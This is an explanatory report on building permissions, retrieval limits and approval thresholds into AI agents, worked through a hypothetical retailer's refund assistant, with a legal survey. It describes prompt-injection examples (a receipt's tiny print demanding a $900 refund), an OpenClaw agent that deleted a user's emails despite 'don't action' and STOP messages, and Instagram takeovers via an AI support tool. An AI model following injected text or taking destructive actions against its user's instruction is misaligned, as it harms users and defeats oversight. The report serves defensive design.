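# Building permissions, retrieval limits and approval thresholds into AI products

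## How AI products read data and take actions, and where limits can be enforced

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, with or without a person watching each step. A tool is an operation in other software that the agent can call, such as reading an email or issuing a refund. Companies now build agents into customer support, office software and programming environments, and they must decide what each agent can access and what it can do without asking. Permissions determine which accounts, data and tools the agent can use, and retrieval limits determine which documents it can draw on. An approval threshold is the point, set by amount, consequence or risk, above which an action needs approval before it runs. A product team can decide all of this while it is still specifying the product.

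A hypothetical online retailer receives 1,000 support messages a day and wants an assistant to handle the routine ones. The assistant can look up orders, read the returns policy and issue refunds. A customer writes that a $48 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

### The path of a request

The language model inside the assistant only takes in and produces text, so it cannot access an order database or a payment system directly. To let it act, the retailer's application sends it the customer's message along with a list of tools, giving each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model may respond with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names one tool and fills in its inputs. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application then runs the matching code and sends the output back to the model, which either replies to the user or makes another call. Teaching material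 such as Aalto University's *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* also stresses that the model selects a tool and the application inspects, validates and executes the call. Ordinary software therefore always receives the request before it is executed and can refuse it.

That moment is one of several. The kettle request passes through seven steps, and software can stop it at each.

| Step | What happens | What software can check |
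|---|---|---|
| 1. Message | The signed-in customer writes to the assistant | Who is asking, and whether this account may use the assistant |
| 2. Retrieval | The application fetches the returns policy and the order record to place in the model's input | Whether this customer and this task may draw on each document |
| 3. Model input | The application sends the model the message, documents, instructions and tool list | Which tools appear on the list at all |
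| 4. Tool call | The model puts out a call to the refund tool | Whether the order and amount fall within the rules, and whether someone must approve first |
| 5. Outside service | The payment provider receives the refund request | Whether these credentials cover refunds, and up to what sum |
| 6. Result | The provider's response goes into the model's input | Whether it contains data the model should not receive |
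| 7. Reply | The application sends the model's text to the customer | Whether it discloses another customer's details |

Steps 3 to 6 can repeat many times within one request, so a check that runs only at the start covers little of what follows. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system.

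Steps 3 and 4 can restrict the same tool to different degrees. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a rule that forbids a whole tool removes it from the model's input. A narrower rule leaves the tool visible to the model and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. A separate program can also carry out step 4. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a proxy that sits between the agent and a tool server and forwards each call, blocks it or asks the user to decide. The proxy works with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

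The checks at steps 4 and 5 overlap, which is useful because the payment provider's own ceiling still applies if the retailer's application has a bug. Microsoft advises that every downstream service re-check roles and scope on each call, because a service that relies on an earlier check becomes the weakest point in the system.

### Instructions, second models and ordinary code

Suppose the retailer provisionally decides that staff must approve any refund above $100. The easiest way to impose this rule is to add it to the model's instructions. This often works, and instructions can express things no formula captures, like being patient with an upset customer. But an instruction only influences the model's output. If the model still outputs a call for a $400 refund, the instruction can't stop the payment. Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction between instructions, which shape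 what the model tries to do, and the application, which determines what the model is allowed to do.

The retailer could instead have a second model, an automated reviewer, read each proposed refund and approve it, block it or pass it to a person. The reviewer can consider context, such as whether the customer's account of the damage makes sense. But because its decision is a model's output, it may approve a refund on one run and not on the next. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, classes such checks as nondeterministic for this reason. It classes enforcement code the same way when a model writes it afresh for each request, because untrusted text can influence that model.

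If the refund is larger than 100, ordinary code holds the call until the system has recorded a staff member's approval. This check is deterministic, so the same input always gets the same answer. Twelve of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed use deterministic enforcement, although that count includes systems that leave the decision to the user. None of the 21 comes with a proof that its enforcement is correct.

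Code can fail because it checks only what somebody thought to write down. In an example from Anthropic, a rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push", which publishes changes to a shared code store, misses the same operation written as "git -C . push". Refund amounts are easier to check because each is a number in a fixed field. But nine refunds of $95 to one customer pass a $100 check unless the code also adds them up, and comparing numbers can't establish whether the kettle was cracked.

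Large vendors therefore tend to recommend combining deterministic controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning, as Díaz and Olive (2025) do in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a refund agent that Google built along these lines, in which the model does the reasoning and the surrounding infrastructure enforces strict limits. As a vendor's demonstration, it is good evidence that engineers can build such a system but weak evidence of how often the system works as intended in use.

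Human approval also depends on where the limit is enforced. If an agent waits for approval only because its instructions tell it to, the wait is only as reliable as the agent's adherence to those instructions.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort email. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox before Yue used it on the real one. Yue's instruction, reproduced in Willison (2026), was to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails. Between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening, Yue sent it a series of messages ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. Yue had to run to the computer and shut the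 processes down there. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written incident record, reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue attributed the failure to compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that a model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the agent software condenses earlier material to let work continue. According to Yue, the real inbox was far larger than the test one and triggered compaction, which dropped the instruction. This is the user's own diagnosis of one incident and doesn't show how often such failures happen, though the mechanism is ordinary. Weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox had shown that the agent followed the instruction when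 it was in the text being processed, but not what the agent would do without it. The stop messages were more text for the model to process, and an intervention from outside the conversation finally stopped the agent.

Yan concludes from the incident that a natural-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary, which seems right. A mail connection without permission to delete would still have prevented the deletion after compaction, as would code that blocked deletion until approval was recorded, because neither depends on the conversation. A more obedient model might not have helped, because a model cannot follow an instruction that is no longer in its input.

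OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, after the incident, describes guardrails in the system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) as "soft guidance only". It says hard enforcement comes from tool policy, approvals, lists of permitted senders and sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment). By default, however, commands on the owner's machine run without approval prompts. The developers describe this as a deliberate choice about user experience for a trusted single user.

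### Prompt injection

Yue's agent lost an instruction from its owner, but an agent can also take instructions from people who have no authority to give them. A model receives its instructions, the customer's message and every retrieved document as text in one input, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to follow and which only to read. Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden prompt leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. At the retailer, a customer might attach a receipt with an instruction in tiny print to refund $900 to a different card.

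Hostile text can reach an AI agent through a message, a retrieved document or a tool's result. Restricting who may write to the agent closes only the first route. OpenClaw's documentation warns that the emails and web pages an agent reads for its owner carry the same risk, and states that prompt injection "is not solved".

An instruction to ignore commands found in documents is part of the same input as the injected text, which can still override it. An automated reviewer that reads the receipt also reads the injected tiny print. A code check that compares the requested $900 with the $100 limit doesn't process the receipt's text, so it holds the payment. The check would still allow an injected request for $90, because it caps the loss on each refund but doesn't detect the attack.

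### Principles from shared computers

Much of the design work for agents applies ideas that computer scientists described in 1975 for protecting the files of people who shared a computer.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should get only the access its task needs. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries needs to read orders but not payroll records. This limits the damage from an accident. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have caused the harm.

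Refusal by default means that the software refuses anything no rule allows. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If the retailer adds a tool for changing delivery addresses and forgets to put it on the list of allowed tools, the assistant cannot use it, and somebody complains the same day. If the retailer instead keeps a list of forbidden tools and forgets to add the new one, the assistant can use it, and normal use does not reveal the error.

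The remaining principle is to check every access and to be suspicious of any design that saves effort by reusing an earlier authorisation decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre illustrates the danger with a hypothetical support agent much like the retailer's. The company gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and, because the agent still relies on stored authorisations, moves from account records to billing and refunds. The principle also applies to every route to the data. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that the built-in file tools and the command line reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

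The 1975 formulation presented these principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves a closer look but may still be sound.

### What "from the start" means

Building limits in means writing them into the product's specification and interfaces before anyone connects tools or data. Course slides from UT Austin reduce the specification to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The answers shape the design of each tool. The retailer could give its assistant a general payment tool that accepts an account and an amount, and rely on later checks to catch misuse. Or it could offer a refund tool that accepts only an order number and an item. The retailer's server would then confirm that the signed-in customer placed the order, look up the price and return the money to the card used for the purchase. Because the refund tool has no field for the $900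 in the tiny print, the kettle conversation could lead to a refund of at most $48, paid to the right person.

Microsoft describes two ways that teams come to give agents too much access. In the first, a team gives an agent a broad role because it is quick to set up and the job looks read-only. The job then grows to include fixing what the agent finds, and the team ends up granting wider access than it intended. In the second, a team grants administrator rights to start a pilot quickly and never narrows them. Other work then comes to depend on the wide access, which is the main reason to expect limits to be harder to add later than at the start.

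This argument is plausible and rests on security experience. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also wants mitigations in the design before development begins, but neither it nor Microsoft compares products that set limits early with products that added them later. A team that sets limits before release knows little about what customers will ask for, and it may guess badly. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant whom Goldman interviewed, sees some people trust agents too much and have to fix the resulting mistakes, while others check every output until the agent saves them no work. OpenClaw advises starting with the smallest access that works and widening it as confidence grows, which partly addresses this problem if someone does widen the access.

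A fair test of early limits must count both the overreach they stop (actions beyond the agent's assigned task) and the legitimate work that still gets done. If the retailer's rules blocked every improper refund but left 300 of the day's 1,000 messages waiting for staff, the company might reasonably decide it had built the wrong limits.

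## Listing the system's possible actions and sorting them by consequence

A product team can't limit actions it doesn't know about, so the first design step is to list every tool the agent can call and every source of data it can read. The list should cover every action the software makes possible, including those nobody expects the agent to take. For example, if the retailer's connection to its payment provider could also send money to a new bank account, the list should include that action.

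Many of the retailer's 1,000 daily messages contain more than one request, such as asking where a parcel is and correcting an email address. That makes about 2,000 requests a day, and the team now wants the assistant to handle them with five actions: looking up orders, drafting replies, issuing refunds, changing an account's email address and closing accounts. The assistant would read the returns policy, order records, account records and past support conversations. The returns policy is public. Past conversations are the hardest source to rate because customers include details that the database has no field for, such as a medical reason for returning a product.

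### The consequence dimensions

The team then rates each action on five dimensions: reversibility, effect on other people, money, data sensitivity and scale.

Reversibility is hard to judge because an undo command may not undo the harm. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever made the change must already be able to restore the state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A mistaken refund fails the second condition because the retailer, though it knows exactly what it paid, needs the customer to return the money.

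From these conditions Waghmare and Sufi derive five levels, each with a suggested default for how freely an agent may act.

| Level | Meaning | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking |
| Restorable | The action meets all three conditions | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or act within an agreed budget |
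| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; this level includes changes to access and credentials | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result, as with disclosed information | Never act alone |

Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then made a legitimate change to it. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change in all eight tests. Similarly, if the retailer fixed one wrong email address by restoring last night's copy of the customer database, it would lose the day's orders.

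Yan's scheme for sorting tools records whether an action stays within the user's own environment or also affects other people, money or the physical world. It separately records whether a tool handles health, financial, location, identity or personal-communication data. The separation matters for actions like opening a bank statement, which reveals a lot of sensitive information without changing anything.

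A scheme that sorts actions mainly by reversibility can underrate the risk of letting a system read sensitive data. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action, mostly by how reversible they are. Based on actions alone, it rates a fully autonomous read-only agent as lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. That ranking is sensible when the main worry is lost money, but it is less convincing for an assistant that reads customers' past conversations, because a leak of those conversations is permanent even if the assistant never changed a record.

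Scale covers how many people or records one call can affect and how often the action runs. A tool that closes a list of accounts can do much more harm than one that closes a single account, even if both actions are undone the same way. Frequency matters because software repeats its mistakes. An employee who misreads the returns policy may issue a few bad refunds before a colleague notices, but an AI assistant could make the same mistake on every refund that day.

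People who already supervise agents weigh similar factors. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants' decisions about permission requests depended on the action's scope and risk, its fit with the task, the environment the agent ran in, and how familiar they were with the agent. They set firmer limits on sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. Because they used agents for software work, the study is weaker evidence of what a retailer's customers would accept. Environment is still worth adding to the list, since deleting records from a test copy is a different action from deleting them from the live database. Fit with the task can't go on a list written in advance, because it depends on what the customer asks for.

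An action's overall rating should usually be its worst score on any dimension. If the scores were averaged, a zero for financial loss could offset the permanent disclosure of someone's address.

### The retailer's action table

The team's first version rates each action as if it had gone wrong.

| Action | Requests a day | Can the retailer undo it? | Effect on people and money | Data involved | Rating |
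|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 1,300 | Nothing changes | None, if the order belongs to the person asking | Name, address, purchases | Low |
| Draft a reply | 440 | Yes, until someone sends it | Little while it remains a draft | Whatever the draft quotes | Low |
| Issue a refund | 200 | Only if the customer returns the money | The retailer loses up to the price of the order | Order and payment details | Depends on the amount |
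| Change an account's email address | 50 | Staff can restore the address, but not what a thief did in the meantime | The owner may lose the account to someone else | Contact and sign-in details | High |
| Close an account | 10 | Staff can reopen it for 30 days, then nobody can | The owner loses order history and store credit | The whole account record | High |

Lookups and drafts make up 1,740 of the 2,000 daily requests, so the difficult design decisions concern the other 260, or 13%. Only 60 of these are email changes and closures, so staff could plausibly review each one. Refunds are harder to classify because a $9 refund and a $900 refund are the same action. The retailer has provisionally set $100 as the point where staff must approve a refund.

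Email changes deserve their high rating, even though a team that sorted actions only by the money they move would put them near the bottom. Many shops send password-reset links to the address on the account, so whoever controls that address can take over the account, along with any saved cards and store credit.

The word "draft" leaves out another action, which is sending the reply. Nobody can take a reply back once the application has sent it to the customer, so the team has to list sending separately and decide whether the assistant or a member of staff does it.

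A team can also change an action's rating by changing the tool. A closed account can be recovered for 30 days only because the retailer chose to keep the data that long. If the tool deleted everything immediately, closing an account would be irreversible. Delaying the deletion may be cheaper than having someone check every closure, although it means the retailer keeps personal data for longer after a customer has asked to leave.

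A high rating calls for care, but automatically refusing the action would be a mistake. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a check that looks for a way to reverse each proposed change and blocks the call if it finds none good enough. They tested it on simulated customer-service tasks with six models. On airline tasks, the average score rose for four models. On retail tasks, it fell for five, and the model that had scored best without the check dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. This is probably because customers often want actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling an order. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the blocks may have had benefits the test didn't count. Even so, a retailer that lost half its completed requests would probably switch the check off.

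### Why the same tool can be harmless or serious

The effect of a tool call depends largely on its arguments, the values the model fills in when it calls the tool, so the tool's name is a poor guide to what a particular call will do. Suppose the retailer's reply tool has a field for where the text should appear. One value saves the text as a note that only staff can see, while another posts it on the public question-and-answer page under a product. If the text includes a customer's home address, the note exposes nothing new, but the public post reveals the address to anyone who views the page, and deleting the post later can't undo that for people who have already read it.

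Broad categories have the same weakness. Yan scripted a day of actions for an experiment, and the category "send or publish" covered both replying to a dinner host and announcing publicly that the user was travelling. A single rule for the category would have to treat both actions the same way.

One remedy is to rate the tool by the worst thing it can do and then lower the rating for narrowly defined safe calls. The reply tool would start with a high rating and drop to low only when the destination field is "staff note". Waghmare and Sufi use this approach, and they give any call that their software doesn't recognise the highest rating. They also warn against lowering a rating merely because a call contains no obviously dangerous word. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes it.

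Optional arguments are easy to overlook. While reviewing ratings for their study, Waghmare and Sufi found that an AI assistant had recommended a rating of "no effect" for a tool that searches a web page because it had missed an option that saves the results to a file.

The other remedy is to split the tool. A staff-note tool and a public-post tool can each have one fixed rating, and the retailer can leave out the second. This works well when a few arguments account for most of the risk. It doesn't help with email changes, because a customer correcting a typing error and a thief taking over an account both enter an ordinary address in the same field. There the team needs evidence from outside the call, such as a confirmation sent to the old address.

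An action's consequences can also depend on what happened earlier in the session. Opening a web page is usually a harmless read, but an agent that has just read private records can leak them by including them in the web address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs through a rule that treats any call able to send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 runs where they could link a successful attack to a specific action, the rule would have required approval for that action every time. A simpler rule that only separated reading from writing would have required it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests and the simpler one 1,895. All of the improvement came from treating web visits as possible leaks. The test used recordings from a single model,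 so it can't show whether people would have refused the attacks when asked.

### How well software can do the sorting

Five tools are easy to rate by hand, but a company that connects its agent to hundreds of tools from different suppliers will want software to do some of the rating. Yan's tool classifier, published in August 2026, provides the most direct evidence of how well this works.

Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and chose 120 for testing, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled each tool from its name, description and list of accepted inputs. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 to 0.89 on statistics where 1 means perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the tools from the same information. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test the model.

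On those 100 unseen tools, the model's action labels exactly matched the people's for 69%. The model matched the main action for 90%, a measure that ignores missing or extra secondary labels, and agreed with them on data sensitivity for 77.8%. Simpler methods did worse. Across all 120 tools, matching keywords such as "delete" found the main action for 78.3%, compared with 90% for the model.

The gap between 69% and 90% matters because a secondary label can be the one that should trigger a rule. For example, if a company has a rule about sending messages, a tool that mainly updates a calendar but also emails the guests needs both labels.

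Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each category of action, which should block every tool in that category. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending the classifier's uncertain cases to a person cut the misses only to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The classifier had labeled most of the missed tools with confidence, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level that triggered a review.

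The labels also sometimes changed between runs. When Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received more than one action label. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time.

At a miss rate of 14%, a company with 100 tools that can delete something would leave about 14 of them outside its rule against deletion. The number might be lower, since Yan deliberately chose hard cases, or higher, since the tools all had honest descriptions and a hostile supplier could write a misleading one. The classifier isn't given the arguments of a call, so it can't distinguish the staff note from the public post. Yan concludes that the classifier should support deterministic enforcement, not replace it. For the experiment with users, Yan relied on labels that a researcher had checked.

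A designer can still use such a classifier to draft the labels. Reviewers should start with the tools it marked as harmless, especially any that can write, send or pay, because that is where the serious errors are. Checking the tools it marked as dangerous mostly finds false alarms. The company should then save and reuse the approved labels, so that a tool that is hard to classify keeps the same category, and check a label again whenever the supplier changes the tool.

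Suppliers' own labels can't replace sorting the actions by consequence. The Model Context Protocol lets a supplier attach hints to a tool, such as that it only reads data or may destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own draft ratings for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. Relying on the hint would have let an action run without approval in 20 cases where their rating required it, and would have required approval in 41 cases where their rating did not.

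Their draft ratings are not a reliable standard either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, 75 matched and 67 of the rest came out higher. Some of the disagreement was about what to count, such as whether a change is still reversible if it automatically notifies someone outside the company. A retailer's own staff could easily disagree about the same question, so it helps to write the reason beside each rating.

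### What the law settles in advance

The law already determines part of the decision for some actions and some kinds of data. Several of the relevant European dates changed during 2026, so older guidance on them may be wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the category the Act regulates most heavily. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the organisation using it to put in place, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which a team would struggle to judge without a list of what the system can do.

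None of this is binding yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The Annex III rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU passed an amending law in July to postpone them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Companies that start early will have to guess what standard they must meet, since *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight counts as effective.

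The retailer's assistant probably falls outside these rules anyway. The European Commission's examples of high-risk areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration and border control, and answering questions about products is unlike any of these. That could change if the retailer reused the assistant to screen job applicants. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says they include a duty to disclose that a person is dealing with an AI system, so if the retailer sells in the EU, it should tell customers that they are talking to one.

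The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is already in force and may directly affect the table. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

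A refund of $48 is unlikely to count as significant. Closing an account at the owner's request is hardly a decision about the owner, but closing it because the assistant suspects fraud may well be one, particularly if the owner loses a large store credit. The retailer should therefore list these as separate actions and make sure a closure for suspected fraud can be referred to an employee with the authority to reopen the account.

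Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default. A company must build safeguards into its systems and, unless someone chooses otherwise, process only the personal data needed for each purpose. When the retailer's assistant answers a delivery question, it shouldn't receive the customer's full purchase history just because that history is in the same database as the delivery details. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, and the law firm Freshfields expects agreement on that package in the first half of 2027.

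HIPAA, the American health privacy law, contains a similar rule with more practical detail. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains that organisations covered by the law must take reasonable steps to limit health information to the minimum needed for a purpose. Their policies must identify who needs access, to which categories of information and under what conditions. Routine disclosures can follow a standard protocol, while unusual ones need individual review. The rule doesn't apply when a health provider requests information for treatment. The regulation's text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* shows that the rule extends to business associates, the contractors that handle health data for these organisations, so it would matter to many AI suppliers that work for hospitals. The rule would apply to the retailer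 only if it moved into something like pharmacy services, but any team could borrow the distinction between routine and unusual requests.

European payment law can require a step that an agent shouldn't complete alone. Under the current directive, PSD2, payment providers must generally use two independent factors, such as a password and a phone, to verify a customer who starts an electronic payment. The rule protects the person paying, so it has little bearing on refunds. But if the retailer let its assistant place orders with a customer's card, the assistant would have to pause while the customer confirmed the payment.

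A new regulation and directive will replace PSD2 (Linklaters). RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* reports that the new rules keep strong customer authentication and add mandatory spending limits and blocking features, which are approval thresholds of a kind. The Council of the EU adopted both texts on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Clifford Chance (2026) expected most of the rules to apply 21 months after they enter into force, in the first half of 2028, but it assumed publication by early summer 2026. The second half of 2028 now looks like the earliest realistic date.

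## Deciding whose authority the system uses and what it can reach

Every order lookup and refund on the retailer's list has to run under some account. That account determines which records the assistant can reach, which calls other services will accept from it, and whose name appears in the logs.

### Three choices of identity

An agent can use the user's own access rights. For example, an employee who wants help with a calendar might let an AI office assistant sign in as them. The agent then has exactly the employee's access, including to files and payments unrelated to the calendar. The logs record the agent's actions as the employee's. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, calls this impersonation and argues that it destroys accountability.

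A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The retailer may already have one for its nightly sales reports, and connecting the assistant to it would take minutes. But a shared account accumulates the access that each of its programs needs. If something goes wrong, the logs don't show which program acted, and changing the password to stop the assistant also stops the reports. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets between agents makes revocation slow and incomplete.

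Microsoft recommends giving the agent a separate identity with a named owner and a stated purpose. The retailer can then choose the agent's permissions individually and switch it off without affecting anything else. This is probably the best base for a support assistant, but it isn't enough on its own. The assistant serves every customer, so its identity must be able to read every customer's orders, and it doesn't show whether the person in this conversation may see a particular order. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists failing to pass on the user's identity as a common mistake, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions. A job that no user starts, such as a nightly stock count, can run on the agent's identity alone, but the kettle refund also needs the customer's identity.

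### Delegated access tokens

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Someone who connects an app to a Google account signs in on Google's page and approves the access the app asks for. Google then issues a temporary access token, which the app attaches to each request. Each token carries one or more scopes, which are sets of operations the app may perform (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025, *MiniScope*).

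An AI agent can use an "on-behalf-of" token to act for a user. To get one, the agent sends its own credential and the user's token to the server that issues tokens. The server returns a new token that identifies the user and the agent in separate fields. An order database, for example, can then check both and log that the agent read an order for a particular customer.

According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), most OAuth tokens work for whoever holds them, and a scope covers an operation without fixing its inputs. A scope for issuing refunds, for example, doesn't specify which order to refund or how much. A spending limit only partly solves this, because an agent with a $500 limit still shouldn't pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes two OAuth extensions that help with both problems. One restricts a token to a single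 service, and the other adds structured details, which could include the order number and amount.

Access tokens don't control how an agent combines its permissions. In an example from *Bounded Agents* (2026), a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email doesn't stop it from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

When one agent hands work to another, ordinary token exchange can give the second agent wider scopes than the first one held, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). If the retailer later adds a specialist refund agent, it needs a rule that no handover can increase access. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers cryptographic methods that enforce this rule, but these methods can't establish that the original grant was sensible.

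### Working out the overlap

An agent should have access only to what the user's, the agent's and the task's permissions all allow. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) builds an authorisation model on this idea. In this model, an agent may use a resource only if the user has rights to it, the user has delegated authority to the agent, and the current session covers it.

Suppose the retailer has records of 600,000 orders. The customer with the cracked kettle placed 14 of them, and three are still within the 30-day refund period: the $48 kettle, a $90 lamp and a $240 blender. The assistant's identity lets it read any order and issue refunds up to the provisional $100 limit.

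| Proposed call | Does the customer's entitlement cover it? | Does the agent's access cover it? | Does the task cover it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the kettle order | Yes | Yes | Yes | The call runs |
| Refund $48 for the kettle | Yes | Yes | Yes | The call runs |
| Refund $90 for the lamp, which the customer hasn't mentioned | Yes | Yes | No | Code refuses it |
| Refund $240 for the blender, which the customer also reports broken | Yes | No | Yes | Staff decide |
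| Read another person's order, whose number the customer typed | No | Yes | Yes | Code refuses it |

As long as the customer asks only about the kettle, the overlap limits the assistant to one order out of 600,000. It also blocks an injected request for $90, which a check on the $100 limit alone would allow.

The customer column has to list what the retailer entitles a customer to request, which here is a refund on their own recent order, paid to the original card. If it listed only what customers can do themselves, the overlap would exclude every refund, because no customer can sign in and move the retailer's money.

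The task column is the hardest to fill in reliably. If the model decides what the task covers after reading an attachment, injected text can widen it. The application could instead ask the customer to pick an order from a list and then fix that choice in code. It makes a large difference where the system enforces the rule that only the user's task can authorise access. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), 7 of 10 attacks succeeded when the rule was an instruction to the model, and none of 70 succeeded when the service enforced it.

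### The Instagram takeovers

In 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that did not properly check whether the person asking owned the account.

Meta announced in March that AI support for Facebook and Instagram would be able to reset passwords and perform other critical account maintenance, as described in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. One of its tools could email a password reset link to people who were locked out of Instagram. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system did not properly verify that the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account. It therefore sent reset links to unconnected addresses, and the recipients could take over any account that lacked two-factor authentication.

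The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people as affected and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents that record about 34,000 affected accounts, of which 20,000 were breached and more than 3,500 lost their usernames. In its letter, Meta calls its Nebraska figure an upper bound because some of the people who used the links may have been the real owners.

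The compromised accounts included those of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official, and attackers posted political messages on both. The attackers could also access private messages, birth dates and contact details, though Meta said it didn't know what they had viewed.

Security researchers call this kind of failure a confused deputy, where a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. Meta's tool needed the power to start a reset for any Instagram account, because any user might get locked out. The attackers had no rights over the accounts they named, but the system treated naming an account and supplying an address as enough. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) traces confused deputies to this mixing of designation (saying which thing you mean) with authority over it.

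Meta said that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path. Willison (2026) argued that the attack hardly counted as prompt injection and criticised Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that allowed takeovers in one step. These explanations are compatible. The missing check belonged in ordinary code, and a more cautious model could not have reliably replaced it, since a model can't know who owns an email address unless another system confirms it. The threat researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security (2026) that human support staff can also fall for such requests.

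Account recovery is an awkward case for the overlap rule because a locked-out person can't sign in, so the system has no user token and the overlap is empty until the person proves ownership some other way. The simplest safe design sends the recovery link only to the address already on file, so the tool needs no address field. This doesn't work for people who have also lost access to their email, who would need a slower route with stronger proof. That is a real drawback, since Meta credits its automated support with a 30% increase in the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts last year.

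Meta disabled the tool on the day it identified the attack, removed the faulty code path and cancelled every outstanding reset link created through it. It also required a security check before anyone could use a potentially affected account. It planned to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. Isaac and Tan report that Meta otherwise kept its AI support products running and paused one experiment.

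The retailer faces the same danger with its 50 email changes a day. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but don't, by default, authorise each call. The retailer's developers would have to write that check themselves.

### Narrowing the access that remains

Within the overlap, the retailer can narrow access by tool, argument, record, environment and time.

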